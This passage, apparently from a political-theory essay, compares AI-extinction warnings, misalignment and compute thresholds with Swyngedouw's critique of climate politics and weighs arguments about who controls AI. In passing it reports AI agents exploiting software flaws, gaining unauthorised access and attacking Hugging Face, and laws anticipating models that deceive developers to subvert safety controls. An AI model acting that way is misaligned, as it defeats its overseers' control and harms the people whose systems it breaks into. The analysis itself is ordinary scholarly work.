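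In Amodei's essay, people who are ill now would lose from delay, which gives them a reason to want speed that healthy people lack. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He treats this as a tension to balance and doesn't present the sick as a party to a dispute, but their inclusion means the essay doesn't describe everyone as a victim in the same way.

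### Who judges what is safe

The Center's signatories give no argument for their claim, so readers have to rely on who the signatories are. This is true even if a single sentence has no room for reasons and the organisers only wanted to start a discussion in which others would supply them. The organisers encouraged this reliance by heading their press release "Top AI Scientists Warn". The list also included company heads, who may have real expertise but are hardly neutral, since they have a large financial interest in AI.

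Amodei asks readers to rely on independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and compares its staff to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is strong against Anthropic's voluntary step but weaker against the whole proposal, since Amodei wants governments to require the same of other companies.

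Others doubt that the evaluators are independent. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, but the experts' neutrality is in dispute, which is why Swyngedouw objects to assuming it.

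This cell could be marked the other way, because Amodei also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". That sentence is about use, however, and the essay is about how fast to build. In the November follow-up he says he believes people can build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well be sincere, but he is describing a decision that a company would make.

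Yudkowsky and Soares trust the industry's experts much less. They call one chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" because they think AI engineering is at the stage of alchemy before chemistry. They rely on argument rather than their own credentials. Yet their treaty would give a great deal of power to another set of specialists, the inspectors who would need to know where the chips are and what people run on them.

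By contrast, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Specialists would presumably advise it, but neither they nor the elites would decide. Her proposal therefore lacks two of Swyngedouw's marks of the post-political, reliance on neutral experts and demands addressed to elites, even though she agrees that AI is dangerously powerful and wants to slow it down. The doubt about climate assemblies applies here too, unless the members may also ask who should own AI.

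### Who has to act

Swyngedouw had in mind a public that begs its leaders to act, like the girl in the Copenhagen film. The employees' letter and Amodei's essay meet his criterion of making demands on elites, but they don't quite fit that picture because the people making the demands are elites too. Amodei addresses other chief executives and governments as someone who deals with them regularly. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he also wants competition law relaxed so that companies in democratic countries can agree on limits among themselves. This is close to what Swyngedouw dislikes about climate governance, where recognised stakeholders check one another. But "populism" is an odd word for it, since nobody in the essay speaks for the people.

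More than a thousand people whose work the companies depend on signed the letter. They could have made themselves its political subject by saying what they would do if nobody listened, such as refusing to work on automated research. In the sentence that Reece (2026) quotes, they write instead that "industry, government, and society at large" may need the option to buy time. Amodei's signature also leaves the letter without a political subject, because when a chief executive signs as one of the employees, the letter no longer distinguishes those who give the orders from those who carry them out.

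"Society at large" can also mean the people who must get used to whatever the companies build. Altman used "society" this way the same summer, when he said that companies might have to slow down to give enough time "for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). His remark isn't part of the letter and doesn't affect its coding, but it shows that a speaker can mention society without giving it anything to decide.

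The book's appeal to ordinary readers is more political than this. It asks voters to press their representatives to stop the companies, which gives them a role and an opponent. But Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to them simply as people who would rather not die, which also describes the companies' shareholders, so the book identifies no particular group to bring about the change.

Such a coalition has partly formed since publication. In an episode of ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres and AI companies combined with the fear of uncontrolled AI in the summer of 2026. She thinks that many on the left had until then seen the safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley set as the companies. She also recalls that the more technocratic safety researchers hesitated over whether to build a mass movement. Soares, meanwhile, went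 on the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson's show. A text can therefore meet the criterion even if its readers later form the coalition it lacks.

### The society that comes afterwards

None of the writers goes beyond a particular demand to a project for a different society. Amodei comes closest. He hopes for "a renaissance of democracy and freedom", and unlike "sustainability" these words have declared opponents, the authoritarian states that he doesn't want to see in the lead, which is why the rating is "partly". But he expects the better society to come from AI itself, and the pacing is meant only to make the transition safe. He asks for no change in who owns the companies or how people share the gains, so the essay still meets the test of having no wider project.

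The Statement on Superintelligence probably leaves out a vision of the future because its signatories are so varied. Bannon and Prince Harry might agree that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, but they would hardly agree on what a good society is. If the organisers had added a paragraph on public ownership or the nation, they would have lost some signatories. A consensus of the kind Swyngedouw describes could come about in this way, without anyone intending to protect the economic order.

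Nearly every text meets the tests in the two rows about the future, so those rows do little to distinguish the texts. Most of the seven marks depend at least partly on a text leaving something out, and short texts leave out most things. A road sign that warns of falling rocks mentions no political future, no group behind the change and no wider project. The 22-word statement from 2023 therefore scores high partly because it is short, and its total is weaker evidence of its signatories' politics than it may seem.

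Length doesn't fully explain the results. The demand in the Statement on Superintelligence has only 30 words and Hinton signed both texts, yet their results differ widely. Much of the gap comes from the organisers' introduction, the only part that mentions the companies, the lost civil liberties and the people who "oppose a rush" to superintelligence. Without it, the statement would meet at least four marks, as many as the book, the letter or the essay. The rest of the gap comes from what the signatories demand.

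### Why prohibition and consent fit badly

The signatories of the one-sentence 2023 statement could all continue their work unchanged. A company head can agree that the risk deserves priority, approve a larger model the same day, and say with some justification that his safety team is how he gives it priority. A prohibition, by contrast, forbids something that particular companies have announced they will do. It therefore identifies who creates the danger, and it divides people into those who would have to stop and those who want them to. It also meets the threshold suggested earlier for reaching the economic frame, a demand to limit what owners may do with their property.

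A prohibition also fits poorly with the endless management that Swyngedouw criticizes. Governments that put a price on carbon have to keep adjusting it, and companies that control the pace of frontier AI development would have to keep judging how fast is too fast. Amodei promises that "Progress will still seem fast". Under his plan, experts would keep watching a danger that stays near year after year, which is fairly close to Swyngedouw's apocalypse that lasts forever. A ban could need as much monitoring to catch violations, but the inspectors would be enforcing a decision that other people had already made.

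But a prohibition doesn't by itself open a dispute about the economic order. Many countries have banned asbestos, and their economies carried on as before. Yudkowsky and Soares propose the most drastic measure in the five texts, yet their book still meets four of the marks. Their only reason for the halt is survival. If researchers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, that reason would disappear, and a translator or a truck driver would have no grounds in the book's argument to keep objecting.

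The Statement on Superintelligence does give the public a say, because it requires public support as well as scientific agreement before the prohibition is lifted. Suppose that in 2035 nearly all scientists are satisfied that a superintelligence would be safe, but most people still refuse it because they fear for their jobs, don't want a private company to own it, or prefer to live among human beings. Under the signatories' demand, the prohibition stays. Nobody has to prove that the refusal is rational or related to safety. People can refuse for reasons that the language of extinction tends to push aside, and the decision to refuse belongs to the public rather than to experts, owners or officials. Mouffe criticized Rawls for letting only "reasonable" people into the agreement, and the requirement of public support has no such test.

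How much the condition matters depends on who measures it, and the signatories don't say who would. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that, in the organisers' polling, 64 per cent agreed with the prohibition and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Another poll could presumably show that the public agrees to lift a ban, and companies are good at improving poll results. They would find it harder to win a referendum or an assembly like Landemore's by advertising. A poll also counts people's opinions without obliging anyone to respond to them, and Corcoran, following Rancière, thinks this is how a people becomes a population.

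In their press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers complain that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". In the statement itself, they ask for "buy-in", a word managers use for staff support of a decision already made. It is less clear that people can refuse buy-in than that they can refuse consent. A reader who takes the word in the managers' sense could reasonably change "partly" to "met" in the row for neutral experts, since the scientists would then decide and the public would only have to be persuaded.

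## Misalignment and compute thresholds compared with CO2

Swyngedouw's third mark, which the comparison of the five warnings left out, is an enemy that is a thing rather than a group of people, as CO2 is in climate policy. An equivalent in AI policy would also have to look foreign to the society it threatens, and people would have to expect all to be well once it is gone. It would help if officials could measure it, as they can CO2.

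The closest candidates for an AI counterpart to CO2 are the misaligned system, which people fear, and the amount of computation used to train a model, which regulators measure. Swyngedouw discusses neither, so the comparison extends his argument.

### Who acts when an AI seizes control

People who warn that an AI might seize control mention only the AI as an actor. Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI has taken over a power grid. Investors will have paid for its training, engineers will have chosen the training methods, executives will have decided it was ready for sale, and a utility company will have connected it to the grid. Any of them could have decided otherwise, but the headline mentions none of them. A headline about CO2 heating the planet also leaves out the people responsible, but no reader thinks the gas decided anything. An AI can plan and act, so blaming it instead of the people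 responsible is more convincing than blaming a gas.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, found this pattern in what influential people wrote about AI. They start from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck's argument that some political concepts both describe a future and mobilise people to bring it about. They treat "artificial intelligence" as one of these concepts, and don't use Swyngedouw's theory.

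They closely read 31 English-language texts, including blog posts, interviews, manifestos and academic papers, and concentrated on the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The sample was purposive, with texts picked to represent different positions instead of drawn at random. They classed 13 texts as enthusiastic about AI and 10 as catastrophist, or deeply negative about its future. Three more presented several views, and five came from critics of both camps. They chose prominent commentators, including computer scientists, investors, economists and journalists, because such people carry authority with the public. They looked for recurring themes, compared the claims with AI research, and then asked what kind of politics the claims implied. The four themes they found were what human beings are, who acts, how the economy works, and time.

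They criticise writers who equate machine intelligence with human intelligence, and writers who treat humanity as a single group that AI affects equally. They quote the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction as an example of speaking for all humanity. They object that AI threatens some jobs more than others, and that workers in poorer countries do much of the menial labour behind it. People organise politically around such divisions, so ignoring those divisions makes organising harder.

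Their theme of agency is most relevant to the third mark. In many of the texts, AI develops by itself and is always about to escape, while people appear only afterwards, to regulate it or regain control. The researchers say this creates "agency without responsibility". Nobody can hold a machine to account, and its makers can offer to manage the risk without accepting responsibility for creating it. They borrow a counter-example from the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli. If a sexist AI system rejects a woman's job application, she is subject to the power of the people who wrote its code and the people who chose to use it.

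They find that enthusiasts treat competitive markets as the natural setting for AI, while catastrophists want regulation, but only against existential threats. They also find that almost everyone describes accelerating change and demands immediate action. Urgency leaves little room for slow democratic decisions, and when the call comes from industry, companies seem the obvious ones to respond. They conclude that public talk about AI politicises the technology while discouraging people from taking part in decisions about it. This conclusion is very close to Swyngedouw's view of the climate, though they reached it in a different way.

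The researchers acknowledge that their sample covers a highly visible but narrow field and that many of the texts are short and simplified for general readers. They also say that the division into camps is artificial and that the four themes are not the only ones. They don't report how many of the 31 texts contain each theme, so readers can't tell how often AI appears as a runaway agent.

Some of their examples fit badly. They quote the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, because it describes digital minds that nobody can control. But the letter also describes AI labs in an "out-of-control race" to build those minds, so it does mention the makers. Their claim that catastrophists draw attention away from labour matters most for Swyngedouw's argument, but it has the least evidence. Most of the quotations in that part come from the investor Marc Andreessen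 and the economist Tyler Cowen, who both complain about regulation. Another comes from Elon Musk, who does discuss work, since he predicts a time without jobs.

Some of their technical evidence is also out of date. They argued from research on GPT-4 and similar models that talk of AI as an agent overstated what it could do. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) had reported that models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. After the Hugging Face attack, "the agents broke in" is an ordinary factual sentence. The earlier researchers' political point still holds, because that sentence can be true and still leave out whoever switched the agents on.

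### Aligned to whom?

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues end with the question "who really rules?", which Koselleck raised in a 1954 letter to Carl Schmitt when the two were discussing whether technology had a power of its own. With AI, one can ask whom a system is aligned to. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan complains that people who made alignment the central problem of AI assumed the challenge was "technical rather than political".

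The definition of misalignment shows what he means, because it refers only to the intentions of developers and users. A system that does what they want is aligned, whatever it does to anyone else. Suppose a landlord's software sets each rent at the most the tenant will pay without moving out. It does what the landlord wanted and what the company advertised, so an engineer would find no fault in it. The tenants object to the goal itself, so work on misalignment won't help them.

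Some researchers define alignment more broadly and want systems to respect the interests of everyone affected. But then someone has to weigh the landlord's interests against the tenants', and engineers have no special standing to do that. Kak raised the same issue at Bletchley by asking, "safety for whom?"

Misalignment most resembles CO2 in that people expect its removal to leave everything else as it is. On this view, governments can remove carbon without otherwise changing the economy, and developers can remove misalignment from AI without changing the companies, their owners or their customers. An unintended goal is treated as something foreign to the system, which without it would be the product the company meant to sell. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want is only a partial exception, since it would also preserve the existing world, including the division between landlords and tenants.

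### A fault with a maker

Misalignment would remain a technical problem under different ownership. Developers in a public laboratory or a workers' cooperative would have the same trouble checking a system's goals if they used the same methods, although these organizations might allow more testing or take more time, which would help.

Describing a model's misalignment also does not excuse its developer. A driver injured when a car's brakes fail describes the failure in order to bring a claim against the manufacturer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, works a little like this. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report any loss of control that kills or injures someone, and any case in which a model uses deceptive techniques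 against its developer to subvert safety controls. The law assumes, as apocalyptic essays do, that models can deceive their developers, but it still places the duty to report on the company. The company has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The duty is fairly light. A large developer that hides an incident or lies about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only if that revenue exceeds $500 million. Private individuals cannot sue over violations. Talk of misalignment therefore need not obscure the developer's role, but legislators have to write that role into law deliberately, and the obligations they impose can be strong or weak.

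### Counting operations

Misalignment has no agreed unit, but regulators can count the calculations used to train a model. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the developer has a legal duty.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips would take about a week to perform 10²⁵ operations and about ten weeks to perform 10²⁶.

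Regulators would prefer to know what a model can do, but nobody knows until it exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use compute as a proxy for capability and risk, and that a compute threshold can trigger an audit before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to pause AI, calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy".

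| Rule | Threshold | Status in November 2026 | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked | The developer had to report to the federal government |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | The developer must publish safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers |
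| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Signed in July 2026 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence (2025) | 10²⁴ | Proposal | Nobody may train the model |

The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company may contest it by showing that its model poses no such risk. In the United States, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, President Trump has since ordered a voluntary scheme for frontier models that sets no numerical threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers.

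### One number for a wide problem

The air contained about 280 parts per million of CO2 before industrialisation and now contains more than 420. Campaigners named the organisation 350.org after the level they wanted to return to. This single figure represented floods, failed harvests and submerged islands, and anybody could see whether it was rising.

European officials use 10²⁵ in a similar way. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. This definition could cover many things, and the threshold turns it into a number that officials can check. Part of the argument in Brussels has since been about the number. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua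 Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

Swyngedouw expects this kind of disagreement within a consensus. Governments and experts can argue at length over whether to set the compute threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, but a translator who has lost her work to software has little reason to care which they choose.

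Compute figures are also less reliable than CO2 measurements in parts per million. Scientists measure CO2 with their own instruments, and the gas directly causes warming. Companies report their own compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no government has an independent technical way to check the reports. Officials could not easily tell whether a developer had split a training run to stay below the threshold.

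The link between compute and danger also changes over time. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts at each answer. Neither the European law nor the revoked American order imposes any duty based on the computing a model does after training.

The compute limits in proposed international bans vary widely, which shows how much choice is involved in setting them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify an amount of compute above which nobody may train a model. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ and the two most lenient at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The CO2 limits that climate campaigners argued over, 350 and 450 parts per million, were much closer together.

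### What the threshold asks of particular firms

A government can set a CO2 target, such as net zero by 2050, without telling any company what it must change. A compute threshold, by contrast, puts duties on identifiable developers, and very few companies can afford to train a model large enough to cross it. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. People who want to dispute what these companies do therefore know whom to challenge, unlike in Swyngedouw's account of an enemy without owners.

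The difference is smaller when one looks at how governments carry out a climate target. The European carbon market covers power stations and factories above a certain size, which also have owners. But governments set a climate target before they imposed duties on firms, and they have imposed duties on AI firms without setting any target.

Swyngedouw criticizes carbon accounting for treating every tonne alike. California's SB 53, by contrast, bases a developer's duties on its revenue as well as on the count of operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers above the revenue limit, so a developer below it with an equally large model has fewer duties.

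The duties leave most decisions with the companies. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law, describe its approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reasonable argument, but starting with transparency means no developer in California needs permission to train a bigger model.

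Legislators had earlier sought stricter rules in SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and to undergo yearly outside audits, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Two years later OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits. Either the industry had come to accept oversight, or audits no longer threatened it much. In September 2026 Newsom asked officials for recommendations on compulsory verification and "kill switches", so the duties that apply above the same threshold may still increase.

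The draft treaty turns the threshold into a ceiling, the closest parallel in AI to a limit on CO2. Its drafters set the ceiling slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and they estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had already passed it by mid-2025. Like the ban that the Statement on Superintelligence demands, the ceiling would affect the economic frame. Yet the drafters would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them, and they expect a technical body to adjust the figure, so even this very radical demand would leave a good deal to experts.

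### Fearing one thing and counting another

In climate politics, people both fear and count CO2. In AI policy, they fear misaligned systems and count compute. The misaligned system fits the third mark in one respect, because removing the fault would leave the rest of the order alone. It fits the rest badly, because it acts and because a particular company made it. Researchers can test how often a model deceives them in a given trial, but no government can add up the misalignment of a whole industry, set a target for it or issue tradable permits. Compute is much easier to administer, but it fits the role of enemy poorly because nobody thinks that 10²⁶ multiplications are dangerous in themselves.

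The rent software does what its owner wants and needs far less compute than a frontier model, so people who look only for misalignment or only at the compute threshold will miss it. The EU AI Act has separate rules for some smaller systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so the threshold does not have to cover the whole problem. Focusing on either misalignment or the threshold still leaves out the companies' right to own the largest models.

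Compute has one political advantage over CO2. O'Sullivan compares it to oil and grain, which people stockpile and control, and worries that treating it as a strategic resource strengthens whoever owns the data centres. He suggests that the public or cooperatives could own some of it, which nobody proposes for CO2 because it is a waste product. In SB 53, California's legislators set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. This is a small step, but it brings the question of who should own the machines into a law that also counts companies' computing operations.

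## Whether a shared threat hides the dispute over who controls AI

Critics who say that fear of extinction hides the dispute over AI usually make several claims at once. The fear may draw attention away from harm that AI already does, leave no time for democratic decisions, turn the people who build AI into its natural guardians, or make the technology look inevitable. O'Sullivan argues all four in his 2025 essay and moves quickly between them. The claims need different kinds of evidence, and any one could be false while the others are true.

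O'Sullivan also thinks the concealment is "neither accidental nor benign". He infers this mostly from who benefits from it, and none of the four arguments depends on this claim.

### Attention and present harms

O'Sullivan complains that people who debate whether a future system might wipe out humanity are not discussing Amazon's warehouse workers, whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. Nor are they discussing the workers, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them. The argument depends on attention being scarce. Space on a front page and time in a committee are limited, but a person can worry about both problems.

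Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with their opening text. One group read only about AI as an existential threat, another only about immediate risks such as bias, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

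The researchers then asked respondents how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third experiment, the largest, respondents thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

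In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051), and the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. The experiments therefore make it unlikely that such headlines distract individual readers from immediate harms, but they don't completely rule it out.

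The experiments can't show what happens to agendas and budgets. A minister who reads about extinction may stay worried about biased software and still devote the next inquiry and its funding to extinction. Participants had also been seeing such headlines since 2023, so if the public's attention had already shifted, the control group's would have too. The published results also concern harms, and someone can be very worried about losing her job to AI without asking who should own it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also leaves open whether such narratives affect institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

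There is less evidence about institutions. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on AI alignment. It gives no comparable figure for research on discrimination or working conditions, so readers can't tell how lopsided the spending is. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that some people on the alignment side dispute that there is an imbalance.

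Loi and colleagues also mention that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. The fellowship is evidence that Open Philanthropy had access to his office, but not that the forums neglected anything. These were presumably the forums that Stephanie Hare contrasted with Bletchley Park because they included unions and civil liberties groups.

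The sources disagree about whether fear of extinction has taken over governments' AI agendas. O'Sullivan says the British body now called the AI Security Institute centres on extreme, hypothetical risks. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found that it also works on misuse, bias and the resilience of society. They add that critics of present harms have influenced the EU AI Act. If fear of extinction has taken over, it has done so unevenly.

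Loi and colleagues argue that present harms can be outweighed even when people notice them. Some philosophers rank problems by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths. Counting a trillion people who would otherwise have lived later raises the figure to about ten billion, which far outweighs a harm such as an unfair dismissal. Loi and colleagues call this an "illusion of neutrality". Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so putting it first seems to favour nobody, but the method treats a rights violation only as a quantity to be outweighed. Their objection is good, but it applies only to people who reason this way, and many people fear extinction simply because they don't want to die.

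The contrast between present and future harm has also become less clear since O'Sullivan wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a present harm of the kind that people worried about loss of control had predicted.

### Too little time to decide

If extinction is at stake, O'Sullivan writes, public deliberation becomes "a luxury we cannot afford", so whoever can act now has to decide. But urgency doesn't determine who should make the decision. Parliaments can act quickly too, and Britain's passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. A temporary halt to AI development would also allow time for deliberation, which is why Landemore can want both a slower pace and a citizens' assembly.

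In *Seductive Salience*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht makes the most open argument for keeping the public out. He expects that the general mood will decide policy on any aspect of AI that becomes prominent in politics, and that voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. He argues that rules for the most advanced systems need precision, so experts and politicians should settle them away from public attention, and political donors should help keep attention off them. He concedes that this delays the public's say and writes that the concern "keeps me up, too", but he answers that elected representatives may first try to find a solution and then let voters judge the result.

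Leicht proposes depoliticisation in the plainest sense, at least for a time. His reason is that public argument is imprecise, not that the end is too close for argument. In his account, the people who see very high odds of doom are the ones willing to gamble on a popular campaign. Fear of extinction has driven them towards public politics, the opposite of what O'Sullivan's argument predicts.

In openDemocracy's *Frontier Politics*, Georg Diez offers another explanation for why democratic decisions come too late. He describes the leading AI companies as acting almost like states without democratic oversight. "The technologists are creating facts on the ground," he writes, "while the democrats are watching." He blames parties and parliaments that still work as they did in the nineteenth century and fail to attract ambitious people. If he is right, democracies would be short of time even without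 warnings of extinction.

### The builders as guardians

O'Sullivan's third argument is about authority. Company heads warn that AI could be catastrophic and that only people who understand it can make it safe. They add that less careful rivals are close behind, so the careful company has to stay ahead. "Speed becomes safety," O'Sullivan writes, "and caution becomes recklessness." The company building AI then appears to be the protector, and a government that slows it down appears to help its reckless rivals.

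O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, citing doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned and board members resigned. He concludes that companies set the rhetoric aside when it clashes with the interests of capital.

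That seems right, but it also weakens his argument that the rhetoric protects those interests. OpenAI's founders had justified its unusual structure by the need to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and that structure gave a few people without shares the formal power to dismiss the head of a very valuable company. The rhetoric had therefore created a rival to the owners, though a weak one. The investors' money and the employees' threat to leave defeated it.

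Loi and colleagues argue that the risk of extinction suits companies because it doesn't threaten their business. The companies keep profiting unless AI escapes control, in which case nobody is left to care about profits. This overlooks the laws that people pass out of fear. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future, a funding network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the technology industry, spent $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, who designed New York's AI law, in a congressional primary in June 2026. Its backers probably wouldn't have spent so much if such laws didn't threaten their business.

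Anthropic and Amodei took the other side, helping to fund Public First, a rival group that spent $15 million supporting Bores. So the guardian's role does attract at least one company. A company that helps elect the legislators who will regulate it has an unusual kind of influence, even if it wants strict rules.

### A technology nobody can stop

O'Sullivan thinks AI has come to seem natural, like the orders Mouffe calls hegemonies. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he takes them to mean "you can't stop us". Loi and colleagues add that treating superintelligence as a given limits every other policy choice, although governments could treat it as one of several outcomes to promote or avoid.

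Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for this belief in one manifesto from each of three rival camps: a statement of the problem by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025), Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2022), which works on present harms with the communities that suffer them. They compared how the texts describe the desired future, the present social order, the role of science, and how much people can still influence.

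Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their preferred remedy. MIRI expects extinction without a worldwide "off switch". Andreessen expects abundance as long as governments stay out of the way. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev think each story narrows the policies people consider, and they would rather judge policies by observable results.

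Andreessen despises talk of doom but believes as firmly as anyone that AI is inevitable, which is evidence against blaming apocalyptic framing for that belief. A 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive.

They rely on one text, which can't represent a movement, and they acknowledge that they don't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. They also use "determinism" loosely. MIRI's forecast is conditional, like a doctor's warning that an untreated infection will kill the patient, so it isn't fatalistic. A demand for a worldwide halt makes sense only if people can stop the technology. The belief that somebody else will build it anyway does close off debate about whether to stop it, and people can hold that belief for purely commercial or military reasons.

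### A test for disputes

Whether the threat hides the dispute over control depends on what people are fighting about. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues asked who controls the means of producing the most advanced AI, who sets the agenda, and who gains or suffers from it. They thought these questions went deeper than the safety testing that dominated Bletchley and similar meetings. Their questions suggest a test with three parts. A dispute reaches control if it concerns:

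- **Ownership:** who owns the companies, the models, the computers or the data.
- **The right to build:** who decides whether a system or a data centre goes ahead.
- **Gains:** who receives the income from AI, and who bears its costs.

One way to tell whether a demand concerns only safeguards is to imagine it fully met. If the owners could still build what they liked and keep the proceeds, provided they did so more carefully, the demand was for safeguards. By this test, a compulsory audit is a safeguard, while a public power to refuse permission affects who controls AI. The test is slightly stricter than the threshold suggested for the climate, because nearly every rule slightly limits what owners may do.

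If a shared threat hides the dispute over who controls AI, people who argue from a danger to everyone should call for safeguards without raising the question of control, while people who argue from other concerns should raise it more often. The cases below come mostly from American politics and are too few to settle whether this is true.

| Dispute | What people demanded or agreed | What it concerns | Did they argue from a danger to everyone? |
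|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | Safeguards | Partly |
| Trump's refusal of guardrails, 2026 | No binding limits | Mostly safeguards | His opponents did |
| Funding networks in the midterms, 2026 | National or state rules | Safeguards | One side, partly |
| Data centres in the midterms, 2026 | Whether to build, and who pays | Right to build, gains | Rarely |
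| Ban on state AI laws, defeated | Who may write the rules | Safeguards | Some opponents did |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | A pause | Right to build | Yes |
| Union demands on workplace AI | A say over its use, control of data | Partly control | No |

### What people fought over

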